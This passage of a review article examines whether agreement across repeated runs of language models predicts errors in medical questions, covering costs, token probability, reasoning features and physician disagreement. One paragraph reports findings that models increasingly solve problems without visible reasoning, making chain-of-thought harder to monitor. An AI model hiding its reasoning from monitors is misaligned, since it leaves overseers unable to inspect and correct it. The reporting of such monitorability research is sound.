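Differences between the models are the most likely explanation. If a model guessed at random among four options, five runs would produce one distinct answer on 0.4% of questions, two on 18%, three on 59% and four on 23%. The wrong answers in Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula's data follow almost the same pattern, at 0.7%, 24%, 59% and 16%. Most of those errors were close to random guesses, which repeated sampling exposes because the answers change between runs. Qwen3-8B made fewer errors, but its wrong answers were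 much more consistent across runs.

Pooling the models also makes the signal look stronger than it is. The weakest Gemma model probably contributed many of the scattered wrong answers, and MedGemma 27B many of the right ones. Some of the contrast between 15.3% and 0.7% may therefore reflect differences between models, which don't help a hospital that uses only one. Wang and colleagues' results, however, may understate the signal, because their system gave the model retrieved documents and further rounds when the runs disagreed. If this corrected some of the contested errors, unanimous errors would make up a larger share of those that remained.

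Agreement can still be useful evidence. Unanimous answers were more likely to be correct in both studies, and Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues found only three errors among 272 consistent diagnoses of common emergencies. But the strength of this evidence depends on the model and the cases. A low rate of unanimous error in a model whose answers often vary is a poor reason to trust agreement in a model that usually repeats the same answer.

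### Whether training makes models repeat themselves

A base language model learns to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by training on preferred and rejected answers or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. If post-training narrows the range of answers without correcting the wrong ones, it will make unanimous errors more common.

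*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to suspect that agreement is weak evidence in medical voting. It reports that the agreement share of a base model is often well calibrated, meaning that it is close to the proportion of those answers that are correct. The paper's explanation is that if a base model gave its most common answers 70% of the time but they were right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by making those answers less likely. Training should therefore remove such errors when the model can predict how its answers will be distributed. Reinforcement learning for instruction-following has a different goal, and in the paper's experiments it disrupted calibration. Written reasoning did too, even in base models, because a model cannot easily predict which answer its reasoning will reach. Agreement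 was reliably calibrated in base models answering without written reasoning, but most medical voting uses post-trained models with written reasoning.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how much post-training narrows a model's answers by sampling ten answers to each TruthfulQA question and grouping them by meaning. For the base version of Qwen3-14B, all ten answers had the same meaning on 1.0% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the post-trained version. Other models changed much less, with rates after post-training of 5.5% for a small Llama model and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. In a test on 790 questions, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered the share of questions with a single meaning from 62% to a still substantial 38%.

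Qwen3-8B, the model in Wang and colleagues' main test, belongs to the family that narrowed most in Liu's test. This may help explain why its medical answers were so often unanimous, though Liu used a larger version and general questions.

Less variety can be a sign of improvement, because a model that stops making scattered mistakes will give more uniform answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. After full post-training, its reasoning version kept 38% of the base model's diversity of meaning and its instruction version kept 34%. But on grade-school mathematics, single-answer accuracy rose from 56% in the base model to 93% in the reasoning version.

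To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among correct answers alone. After they excluded wrong answers, 83% of the loss in diversity remained on a test of following instructions, compared with 38% on a programming test. Correct answers therefore did become less varied, by an amount that depended on the task and the training data. The reasoning version lost most of its diversity when it was trained on the outputs of just two other models, and switching off written reasoning did not restore it. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) likewise found that diversity fell at every stage from base model to reinforcement learning.

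These measurements cover all answers, but referral depends on the wrong ones. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) looked at wrong answers from four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven mostly general and financial tests. Depending on the test, every sampled answer fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the wrong answers. The 99% figure is probably inflated because it comes from financial summaries with easily confused names, which the researchers grouped by embedding similarity. For GPT-5.4, a finer similarity measure had an AUROC of 0.750 on the same summaries, while ordinary semantic entropy was at chance, so the answers differed in ways the grouping had hidden.

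The closest thing to a direct test is *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026). It found that a Llama model gave identical text in all ten runs for about 12% of its wrong answers on a reading test. The researchers then trained models on several differently worded versions of each correct answer. On one set of general questions, with the threshold set to pass 80% of right answers, the share of wrong answers that semantic entropy missed fell from 33.7% to 19.0%. The training made wrong answers vary more than right ones, which suggests that some unanimous errors result from how developers train models. However, accuracy fell on one of the three tests, and ordinary fine-tuning also improved detection in several cases.

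The medical evidence is thinner and points both ways. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula hypothesise that medical training narrowed MedGemma 4B towards confident, template-like answers, but the model's recovery under voting on PubMedQA suggests that many of its errors there were variable. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, which had extensive medical training, had a lower rate of unanimous error than Qwen3-8B. A better test, possible with open models such as Olmo 3, would count unanimous errors on the same clinical questions before and after each stage of training.

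## The view that repeated sampling costs more than it returns

Even where agreement is informative, a service has to run the model several times on every case, including the many that a single run would have answered correctly. Some researchers think the benefit is usually too small to justify the extra runs, or that one run can provide an equally good warning. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues take the second view in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, and call strategies such as answering a question dozens of times "impractical in a clinical setting". Supporters of repeated sampling accept part of the criticism. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, whose simulated triage is among the best evidence for referring cases when runs disagree, also describe checking consistency across five runs as computationally demanding.

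### Tokens, money and waiting time

Providers usually charge one price for the tokens a model reads and another for those it writes. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula therefore calculate the cost of a query, before any document retrieval, as:

cost = input price × input tokens + output price × output tokens

Asking a model the same question N times multiplies both input and output tokens by N. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula estimate that a direct answer takes about 20 output tokens, one reasoned run 200 and five reasoned runs 1,000. On these estimates, one reasoned run costs about 3 times as much as a direct answer and five cost about 15 times as much, so repetition accounts for a factor of five and written reasoning for a factor of three.

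The factor of 15 applies to short questions. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula list representative prices for Gemma-3 27B of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, their multipliers fit a question of about 140 tokens. A patient record of 2,000 tokens costs much more to read, so the reasoning adds relatively little:

| | Direct answer | One reasoned run | Five reasoned runs |
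|---|---|---|---|
| A million questions of 140 tokens | $18 | $54 | $270 |
| A million questions of 2,000 tokens | $204 | $240 | $1,200 |

With the longer input, five runs with reasoning cost about 6 times as much as a direct answer. In both cases the cost is at most about a tenth of a cent per question. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula use these prices to approximate the running costs of a hospital's own hardware, which also has to be large enough to handle the busiest hour.

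Waiting time grows with the number of runs only if the system makes them one after another. By one estimate, Gemma-3 27B can write at most about 35 tokens per second on an A100, a data-centre chip. At that speed, a 200-token run that includes reasoning takes about 6 seconds, and five in a row take 29. On an ordinary computer processor, at 3 tokens per second, the same five runs take more than five minutes. If the runs happen in parallel, the clinician waits only for the slowest one. But the total computation stays the same, so a hospital with one busy chip must buy another or make other users wait.

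A service could instead generate one continuous line of reasoning of 1,024 tokens, which uses about as many tokens as a five-run vote. For MedGemma 27B, the long line was more accurate than the vote on MIRAGE, where the model had to rely on memory. On PubMedQA questions with the abstract supplied, the long line scored 70.1% and the vote 75.2%, while a direct answer using a fifteenth of the vote's tokens scored 74.7%. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula attribute the long line's lower score to "overthinking", in which a model keeps reasoning and abandons an answer it had read correctly. Long reasoning also cannot run in parallel, because each part builds on the one before.

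For a medical agent, every extra run is a whole extra consultation. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of runs while keeping the release threshold at 0.90. The case counts here follow from their percentages:

| Runs per case | Cases released, of 551 | Wrong diagnoses released | Accuracy of released diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 285 | 7 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 272 | 3 | 98.9% |
| 10 | 255 | 1 | 99.6% |

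Going from three runs to five took 1,102 extra consultations and stopped the release of four more errors, or about 275 consultations per error. Going from five to ten took another 2,755 and stopped two more, or about 1,380 per error. The second increase also sent 17 more cases to clinicians. The error counts are too small for these ratios to be precise, but returns clearly diminish. The extra runs may still be good value. If a simulated consultation cost two cents of computing, stopping one more error would cost about $28 at the higher rate, far less than most missed diagnoses cost.

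### Twenty runs on 94 ultrasound cases

Han and colleagues measured the costs and the benefits on the same cases. They ran each of their 94 ultrasound quizzes 20 times on four commercial models. GPT-5, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and Gemini-3-Pro reasoned at length before answering, and GPT-4o did not. The table shows how many cases each model got right, with the average time and tokens per case:

| Model | Right, 1 run | Right, vote of 10 | Right, vote of 20 | Seconds, 1 run | Seconds, 20 runs | Tokens, 1 run | Tokens, 20 runs |
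|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 70 | 69 | 68 | 55 | 1,104 | 8,774 | 178,114 |
| GPT-5 | 63 | 65 | 64 | 71 | 1,768 | 6,348 | 127,879 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 46 | 52 | 52 | 29 | 750 | 5,551 | 110,344 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 43 | 44 | 6 | 118 | 4,353 | 86,877 |

Repeated sampling used many tokens for little gain in accuracy. GPT-5's 19 extra runs per case used 11.4 million tokens across the 94 cases and produced one more right answer. Voting with Gemini-3-Pro used even more tokens and reduced its right answers by two. Claude-4.5-Sonnet gained six right answers from ten runs, the only statistically significant improvement. But a single run of GPT-5 got 11 more cases right than that vote with about a ninth of the tokens, so a service with a choice of models would have done better to switch models than to vote.

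The runs agreed too often for voting to change much. Han and colleagues found a Fleiss' kappa between 0.73 and 0.80 for all four models, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Gemini-3-Pro was the most consistent, and they suggest that it tended to repeat its errors.

The times in the table add up the runs as if they had been done one after another. GPT-5's half-hour per case would be unacceptable in most clinics, but running the calls in parallel would avoid nearly all of that wait. Slow calls would still be a problem, since five of GPT-5's 1,880 calls took more than 500 seconds. A service that waited for all 20 parallel runs could have waited over eight minutes on up to five of the 94 cases. It could avoid this by scoring only the first 18 answers to arrive.

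The dollar cost of a case depends on the provider's price. At an average of $1 per million tokens, one run of GPT-5 would cost 0.6 cents and 20 runs would cost 13 cents. At $10 per million, they would cost 6 cents and $1.28. Even $1.28 buys very little of a radiologist's time, so expense is a weak objection to repeated sampling for difficult scans. It matters more for a service that answers millions of routine questions.

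### Which score was worth the runs

Repeated sampling looks better as a source of warnings. Han and colleagues also asked each model to state a confidence from 0% to 100% with every answer, which let them compare scores from one run and from 20. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Stated confidence, first run | Stated confidence, average | Agreement share | Normalised entropy | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
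| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.532 | 0.661 | 0.790 | 0.779 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.740 | 0.755 | 0.767 |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.668 | 0.671 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.629 |

For Gemini-3-Pro, using 20 runs instead of one turned a useless signal into a good one. For GPT-5 and Claude-4.5-Sonnet, the confidence stated in the first run ranked answers about as well as agreement across all 20 runs. The comparison is not exact, because the stated confidence applies to the first answer and the agreement share applies to the majority answer. The intervals are also wide, with only 94 cases. For GPT-5, they run from 0.61 to 0.83 for the first stated confidence and from 0.63 to 0.85 for the agreement share.

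Han and colleagues attribute the first run's advantage over the average to chance in sampling, since a first answer should be no better than any later one. These two results are therefore a poor reason for a hospital to rely on a single stated confidence.

The hybrid score, which Han and colleagues call the Top Weighted Score, combines agreement with stated confidence. For each option, it is:

score = agreement share of the option × average confidence stated in the runs that chose it

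The system returns the option with the highest score. In the triage example, if the average stated confidence is 80% for the seven emergency department runs and 90% for the two clinic runs, and the stated confidence is 70% for the one home care run, the scores are 56, 18 and 7, so the system returns the emergency department. A less common answer can win if its stated confidence is much higher.

The hybrid had the highest AUROC for every model except Claude-4.5-Sonnet and was the only score significantly better than guessing for GPT-4o. But Han and colleagues devised it on the same 94 cases, so it may be overfitted. They call for a test on independent data. Its lead over the agreement share was also small, at 0.01 to 0.05.

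Calibration improved more, with GPT-5's expected calibration error falling from 0.206 for the agreement share to 0.098 for the hybrid. Part of this improvement may come simply from lowering the scores. GPT-4o's runs usually agreed although it was right on fewer than half the cases, so its agreement shares were far too high as probabilities. Multiplying them by a number slightly below 1 brings them closer to its actual accuracy, whether or not that number carries information about the case.

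Han and colleagues report that about ten runs per case were enough to stabilise ranking and calibration. Five seemed too few for Gemini-3-Pro, because the correlation between its agreement share and correctness rose from 0.35 after five runs to about 0.5 after fifteen. For GPT-5, the correlation for normalised entropy rose only from 0.38 to 0.41 over the same range, and for GPT-4o neither measure correlated significantly with correctness at any number of runs. Ten is therefore a reasonable starting point, but not a rule for every model. Ten runs would use half as many tokens as 20, but GPT-5 would still use about 64,000 per case.

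### Token probability from a single run

For some questions, repeated sampling uses extra computation to estimate a number the software has already computed. Suppose a model answers the triage question with a single letter and no written reasoning, and gives the letter for the emergency department a probability of 0.7. One run is enough to read off that probability, whereas ten runs at temperature 1 give only a rough estimate of it.

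Written reasoning changes this. The probability of answer a then depends on all the lines of reasoning r that the model might write:

P(a) = Σ P(r) × P(a | r), summed over all r

A single run follows only one line of reasoning, so it gives the probability of an answer given that reasoning, P(a | r). This is often close to 1 because the reasoning has already settled on an answer. If 70% of the possible lines of reasoning lead to the emergency department and 30% to the clinic, one run may show a probability of 0.99 for either, and only repeated runs would reveal the split.

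The evidence broadly fits this account. Bentegeac and colleagues had nine models answer 2,522 MedQA questions with a letter and a stated confidence, without reasoning first. The token probability of the letter had an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o and about 0.7 for the weakest models. When Zhang and colleagues scored the diagnosis at the end of a long consultation, token probability performed much worse than consistency.

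GPT-4o's results would support a referral rule that needs only one run per question. At the best threshold, 79% of its right answers and 13% of its wrong ones had a high enough probability to pass. Given its overall accuracy of 89%, a service would release about 72% of answers, and 98% of those would be right. The threshold rounds to a probability of 100%, so the software has to distinguish values such as 99.6% and 99.9%. Bentegeac and colleagues also chose the threshold on the questions they used to test it, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. The signal was weaker for small models in a less familiar language, with AUROCs of only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B on exam questions from mainland China.

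A test on hospital records gave a much worse result. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) turned the vital signs, laboratory results and other recorded data of 660 patients into text. They asked two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, whether each patient had sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. The probability of "yes" had an average AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing. The probability was always between 0.323 and 0.337, so it barely varied between patients.

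This finding does not directly contradict the exam results. Gao and colleagues measured whether patients with a disease received higher scores than patients without it, whereas Bentegeac and colleagues measured whether right answers received higher scores than wrong ones. A model's scores can be useless for identifying sick patients and still give some warning of wrong answers. The hospital test does show that a token probability is not the probability of a disease. Repeated sampling would not have helped, because if runs followed those probabilities, about a third of the runs for each patient would have answered "yes", whether or not the patient had the disease.

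### Stated confidence and the text of the reasoning

Asking a model how confident it is takes almost no extra computation, but older models' replies were of little use. In the test by Bentegeac and colleagues, all nine models typically gave a confidence above 80%, usually in multiples of five, and GPT-3.5's median was 100%. The AUROC of these scores ranged from about 0.5 to about 0.7. In the hospital test by Gao and colleagues, the average AUROC was 0.51. The first-run results for GPT-5 and Claude-4.5-Sonnet suggest that newer models may do better, though the confidence scores from Gemini-3-Pro, the most accurate of the four models on the ultrasound cases, were no better than guessing.

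A different approach looks for hesitation in the written reasoning. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) compared methods for estimating uncertainty on clinical questions across ten open models. The entropy of ten sampled answers worked best overall. Most single-run methods did poorly, including the average token probability over a whole written answer. That average includes many words besides the answer letter, which may be why it did so much worse than the probability of the letter alone.

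They then tried three features that software can count in a single run:

- the number of tokens in the reasoning
- the number of questions the model poses to itself
- the number of times it writes "Wait"

In one example, DeepSeek-R1-70B answers a question about which heart murmur to expect in a tall young man with ripping chest pain. It switches between two kinds of murmur, writing "Wait" several times, and concludes that none of the options is diastolic, although option B is. A clinician reading the text would have good reason to check the answer.

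Testoni and Calixto fitted a linear formula to 40% of the questions, using the known answers, and tested it on the rest. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, with each feature rescaled, it was:

confidence = 0.827 − 0.093 × tokens − 0.020 × questions − 0.084 × waits

Longer and more hesitant reasoning therefore meant lower confidence. The formula came close to ten-run entropy in both ranking and calibration, and it did the same for s1.1-32B, the only other model tested this way. For s1.1-32B, however, the coefficient for "Wait" was positive, at 0.071, so for reasoning of a given length, more interruptions went with slightly better answers. A service would have to refit the formula for each model, and perhaps for each specialty. In less common fields such as occupational therapy, the features worked well for DeepSeek-R1-70B but gave only a limited improvement for s1.1-32B.

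### What a provider may withhold

Repeated sampling and stated confidence require only the model's answers, so they work with any model. Token probabilities are available only if the provider supplies them. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024 because neither model's programming interface provided them. The reasoning features need the full reasoning text, which a provider may hide or replace with a summary, though the length is still available if the provider bills for hidden reasoning by the token. A hospital that uses a closed model may therefore have to choose between paying for more runs and trusting the model's stated confidence.

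Reasoning text may also become less informative. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the main result was that GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improves as base models get better at predicting text, so it will probably keep growing.

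If a model reaches a diagnosis without writing out its reasoning, there are no expressions of hesitation to count. Token probability could then become more useful, because a few tokens in the direct answer would again carry most of the model's uncertainty. Neither study tested this on clinical questions.

### Stopping early

A service can reduce the cost of sampling by using more runs only where they are likely to matter. Han and colleagues cite earlier work in which this adaptive sampling kept accuracy similar at much lower cost, but they did not test it on their ultrasound cases.

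One simple rule makes three runs, stops if they agree and otherwise continues to ten. For a question with two options, the savings depend on how strongly the model prefers one of them:

| Chance that a run gives the more common answer | First three runs agree | Average number of runs | All ten runs would agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 97% | 3.2 | 90% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 4.9 | 35% |
| 0.70 | 37% | 7.4 | 3% |
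| 0.50 | 25% | 8.3 | 0.2% |

The rule saves about two thirds of the runs when the model nearly always gives the same answer, but it suits voting much better than referral. In the third row, the model changes its answer in three runs out of ten, which should worry a clinician. Its answers would all agree 37% of the time after three runs, but only 3% of the time after ten. Similarly, in the results from Zhang and colleagues, three runs let through seven wrong diagnoses and ten runs let through one.

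A service can skip some runs without changing any decision. Suppose it plans ten runs per case and releases an answer only if at least nine agree. Once every answer has at least two runs against it, none can reach nine, and the service can refer the case immediately. If the first four triage runs alternate between the emergency department and the clinic, the other six are unnecessary. If the first nine runs agree, the tenth is unnecessary. Stopping early saves the most runs when the answers conflict, so it helps little if the runs agree on nearly every case.

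Making runs one at a time saves the most tokens but brings back the delay that parallel runs avoid. Batches are a compromise, since three parallel runs, followed by seven more if necessary, take about as long as two runs in a row.

The medical system that Wang and colleagues tested worked similarly, adding rounds only when its first eight runs disagreed. This saved computation on most MedQA questions, but the system did not recheck the unanimous errors described earlier.

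A service could also use a signal that takes little compute to choose which cases to sample repeatedly. With GPT-4o's figures on MedQA, it could release the 72% of answers with a high token probability after one run and make ten more runs for the other 28%, an average of 3.8 runs per question. The single evidence check by Qiu and colleagues matched five-run consistency on common emergencies and needs no extra runs. It is probably the most serious challenge to repeated sampling in a realistic clinical task, although the result comes from records at one hospital.

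### Predicting entropy from internal states

An entropy probe moves the cost of sampling from each patient to a single training stage. The developer samples several answers to each of many training questions, computes the semantic entropy and labels each question as high or low. The developer also records the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the question. A simple classifier then learns to predict the label:

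P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. After training, the service needs only one run per case. If training takes ten runs on each of 1,000 questions, it uses 10,000 runs in total. The probe then saves nine runs per case compared with ten-run sampling, so the savings offset the training runs after about 1,100 cases.

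The hospital test by Gao and colleagues offers some indirect support. For each patient, they extracted 4,096 internal numbers from Mistral-7B, or 8,192 from Llama3-70B, and trained a classifier to predict the three diagnoses from them. It consistently did better than token probability and stated confidence. For sepsis, the classifier using Mistral-7B's numbers had an AUROC of 0.71, so the model's internal state contained information about the patients that its "yes" probability did not. But the classifier predicted disease rather than entropy, and the same kind of classifier did better still when trained directly on the patients' data, without a language model.

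Probes require access to a model's internals, so in practice hospitals can use them only with open models. They also predict a measure that misses unanimous errors, so even a perfect probe would rate those errors as safe.

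## How well disagreement predicts error in different clinical tasks

Extra runs are worthwhile only if disagreement among them predicts errors, and how well it does so varies a great deal between clinical tasks. Eryılmaz and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by applying one procedure to several kinds of medical question. They found that disagreement ranged from a useful predictor of error to one barely better than guessing.

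### One procedure on different tasks

Eryılmaz and colleagues registered their plan before running the study, which left less room to pick favourable analyses. They tested seven open-weight models on five datasets, first comparing 12 ways of prompting, from asking for a direct answer to making the model verify its work in several passes. They ran each combination with ten random seeds. Elaborate prompting did not reliably help. Of 176 comparisons with the baseline, 52 were significantly better and 54 significantly worse, and the best technique added 2.9 points.

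They then asked each question ten more times with a plain prompt. Using ten runs for a vote changed accuracy by 0.15 of a point. Using them to measure answer entropy gave these results on four of the datasets:

| Dataset | Task | AUROC (95% interval) | Accuracy gained by withholding the least certain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongHealth | Questions about long, fictional patient records | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) | 10.2 points |
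| BioASQ | Biomedical research questions | 0.69 (0.65–0.72) | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe, from a research abstract | 0.58 (0.56–0.60) | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Where an emergency patient goes next | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 4.3 points |

Doubling each gain in the last column gives the difference in accuracy between the answered and withheld halves. In the emergency cases, the answered half is 4.3 points more accurate than the whole set, so the withheld half must be 4.3 points less accurate. Clinicians reviewing the withheld cases would therefore find only 8.6 more errors per hundred than in the answered cases, compared with about 20 more on LongHealth.

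The LongHealth test has 400 questions, but its AUROC was calculated from 1,559 scored answers, so the figures probably combine results from several models. A hospital that uses only one of them could see a better or worse result.

Eryılmaz and colleagues attribute the spread to how arbitrary the errors are. On LongHealth, average agreement among the runs was 0.94 for right answers and 0.77 for wrong ones, a gap wide enough for a threshold to help tell them apart. On emergency disposition, the figures were 0.83 and 0.79, a difference of less than half a run out of ten.

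Their own figures suggest a somewhat different explanation. The models' wrong answers were about as consistent on disposition (0.79) as on LongHealth (0.77), so their errors were hardly more systematic. The larger change was in the consistency of right answers, which fell from 0.94 on LongHealth to 0.83 on disposition, where a right answer is one that matches the record. This would be expected if the outcome partly depended on things the record leaves out, such as whether anyone could look after the patient at home.

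Grouping free-text answers by entailment gave an AUROC of 0.692, only slightly higher than the 0.686 from grouping them by simple rules.

### The same signal across studies

Older results from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, all since replaced, show a similar spread. Physicians graded the models' open-ended answers to patient scenarios from exams, published case reports and hospital practice. Agreement across 15 runs, measured by embedding similarity, had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.79 for diagnosis. It usually worked less well for treatment choices. From diagnosis to treatment, the AUROC of the best consistency measure fell from 0.79 to 0.71 for GPT-4 and from 0.77 to 0.56 for Llama 2, but rose from 0.68 to 0.75 for Llama 3. The similarity scores also clustered between 0.8 and 1.0, so they could not be read as probabilities without recalibration.

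The table sets these figures beside others from medical tests. The last row uses a single run, for comparison.

| Source | Task | Models | Runs | Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Diagnosing seven common emergencies | GLM-4.5-Air | 5 | Similarity of diagnoses | 0.860 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Diagnosing published case reports | Qwen-3.5 | 5 | Similarity of diagnoses | 0.719 |
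| Han and colleagues | Ultrasound quizzes | Four commercial models | 20 | Agreement share | 0.577–0.790 |
| Penny-Dimri and colleagues | Obstetrics exam, short written answers | GPT-4o | 10 | Semantic entropy | 0.76 |
| Tests on older models | Open-ended diagnosis | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Llama 3 | 15 | Best consistency measure | 0.68–0.79 |
| Tests on older models | Open-ended treatment | The same four | 15 | Best consistency measure | 0.56–0.75 |
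| Eryılmaz and colleagues | Long patient records | Open models | 10 | Answer entropy | 0.73 |
| Eryılmaz and colleagues | Emergency disposition | Open models | 10 | Answer entropy | 0.56 |
| Wang and colleagues | MedQA, with further rounds until the runs agree | Qwen3-8B | 8 per round | Agreement in the final round | 0.512 |
| *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* | Licensing exam, letter answers | GPT-4, GPT-4o | 1 | Token probability | 0.82, 0.87 |

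An average of the last column would describe no clinical service, because the rows differ in much more than the task.

### Why the figures differ

How well disagreement predicts error can depend as much on the model as on the task. Han and colleagues tested four models on the same ultrasound cases, and their AUROCs differed widely. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* shows nearly as wide a range on 500 general exam questions, from 0.653 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.809 for Phi-3-mini. A difference of 0.15 between two clinical tasks tested on different models may therefore be due entirely to the models.

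How well disagreement predicts error also depends on which cases are tested. The 0.512 in the table is low because the system adds rounds until its runs agree, so most final votes are unanimous and there is almost no disagreement left to rank them by. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports similarly low values on general questions when only answers with a model confidence of at least 0.95 were tested. Among 500 right and 500 wrong answers from each model, agreement across ten runs had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for a Qwen model. A signal can work well over a whole test because it identifies the obviously unreliable answers, but still be useless among the answers a service would want to release.

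**The base error rate** has no direct effect on AUROC, but it largely determines what a clinician gets from the signal. Suppose a rule flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. Applied to 1,000 cases, it gives:

| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Flagged cases that are errors | Error rate among released cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 180 | 25% | 5% |
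| 400 | 240 | 120 | 67% | 25% |

In the second row, the rule looks efficient because two of every three reviews find an error, but the answers it releases are far more dangerous. The gain from withholding answers is just as hard to compare. The agent tested by Zhang and colleagues was wrong on 9.4% of emergency cases, so withholding could add at most 9.4 points to its accuracy, and it added 8.3. On LongHealth, the gain was 10.2 points despite a much lower AUROC, because there were more errors to remove.

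**The answer format** limits how far runs can differ. On a yes-or-no question, every wrong run gives the same wrong answer. This probably contributes to the weak result on PubMedQA, which allows only three answers. When a question allows several answers to be right, the model can choose many combinations, and consistency drops, perhaps for trivial reasons. In *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling*, four recent models repeated their answers to 93% to 95% of single-choice questions about the blood disorder thalassaemia, but to only 72% to 84% of multiple-choice questions. A referral threshold set on single-choice questions would therefore trigger far too many referrals on multiple-choice ones.

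The answer format can also change the advice itself. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin et al., 2026) tested how well 12 models judge the urgency of a patient's problem. Each model answered each case five times by choosing one of four levels of care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now, and five times by writing an ordinary reply to the patient. On 527 clear cases, Claude Opus 4.7's most common answer was not urgent enough 7.1% of the time when it chose from the list and 25.6% of the time when it wrote a reply. Across the models, when the two formats led to different levels of urgency, the written reply was less urgent 91% of the time.

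A second model judged the urgency of the replies, and its judgements matched human ones about as often as two humans matched each other, so the shift is probably real. Five replies could all share the shift, so repeating the conversation might not reveal it.

**Doubtful reference answers** are a particular problem in emergency care. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) cites one study in which staff assigned the correct triage level in only 34.1% of children's visits, and another that found mistakes in about 32% of adult visits. Such mistakes pull a measured AUROC towards 0.5. Let a be the fraction of answers marked right that are really wrong, and b the fraction marked wrong that are really right. If agreement among the runs is unrelated to which labels are mistaken, then:

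observed AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

With a true AUROC of 0.80, a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, the observed AUROC is 0.65, so a respectable signal would look mediocre because of the answer key.

The formula also gives the amount of mislabelling needed to explain the disposition result. To turn LongHealth's 0.73 into 0.56, a and b would have to add up to about 0.74. This would happen if, for instance, a quarter of the answers labelled right were wrong and about half of those labelled wrong were right. Emergency records are noisy, but probably not that noisy, so the signal itself is likely to be weaker on this task.

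### Model error or clinical ambiguity

Runs may disagree because the model is unreliable on the case, or because competent clinicians would also differ on it. Referral makes sense either way, but the clinician needs to correct the model's answer in the first situation and discuss the decision with the patient in the second. If the runs agree on a contested decision, the clinician may not realise that there is anything to discuss.

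*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether models vary on the same cases as physicians. The researchers wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a very premature newborn has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue, but several clinicians think the procedures have become disproportionate. The options are to place a new line and continue intensive care, or to remove the breathing tube and give comfort care. Twenty-five US physicians answered every case once, and 12 models answered each case ten times at temperature 1.

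Disagreement among a model's runs gave almost no indication of which cases divided the physicians. The median entropy of the physicians' answers was 0.855 bits, which corresponds to 18 choosing one option and 7 the other. For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy was zero. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' entropy across the cases averaged −0.005, and the highest for any model was 0.29.

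This result holds up fairly well. Dropping the instruction to choose one option barely changed the models' consistency. Paraphrasing the parts of a case that express its values rarely changed the decision, but reversing those values, for example by making the patient prefer the other treatment, often did, so the models were responding to the content of the case. They also frequently mentioned considerations on both sides before choosing, so the ambiguity was visible in their text but not in the vote. One limitation is that the physicians were volunteers, recruited mainly from academic centres. Another is that disagreement cannot track anything in a model whose answers hardly ever vary, so the near-zero correlation reflects the models' rigidity more than the meaning of disagreement when it does occur.

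Triage advice shows the same mismatch in a less extreme form. Linzmayer and colleagues had five emergency physicians rate each of 667 cases, and set aside 217 on which the physicians' agreement was barely better than chance. No model's five answers closely matched the spread of the physicians' ratings, and the models' answers generally varied less. Five runs cannot reproduce a distribution exactly, but that does not explain why the models' answers tended to agree more than the physicians' ratings did.

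A model may be better at describing ambiguity than at reflecting it in varied answers. Linzmayer and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings and asked it what the physicians disagreed about. An expert reviewed 20 of the most ambiguous cases and scored every explanation at least 4 out of 5, but agreed with the model's final choice in only 10. However, a service assessing a new patient would not have physicians' ratings to give the model.

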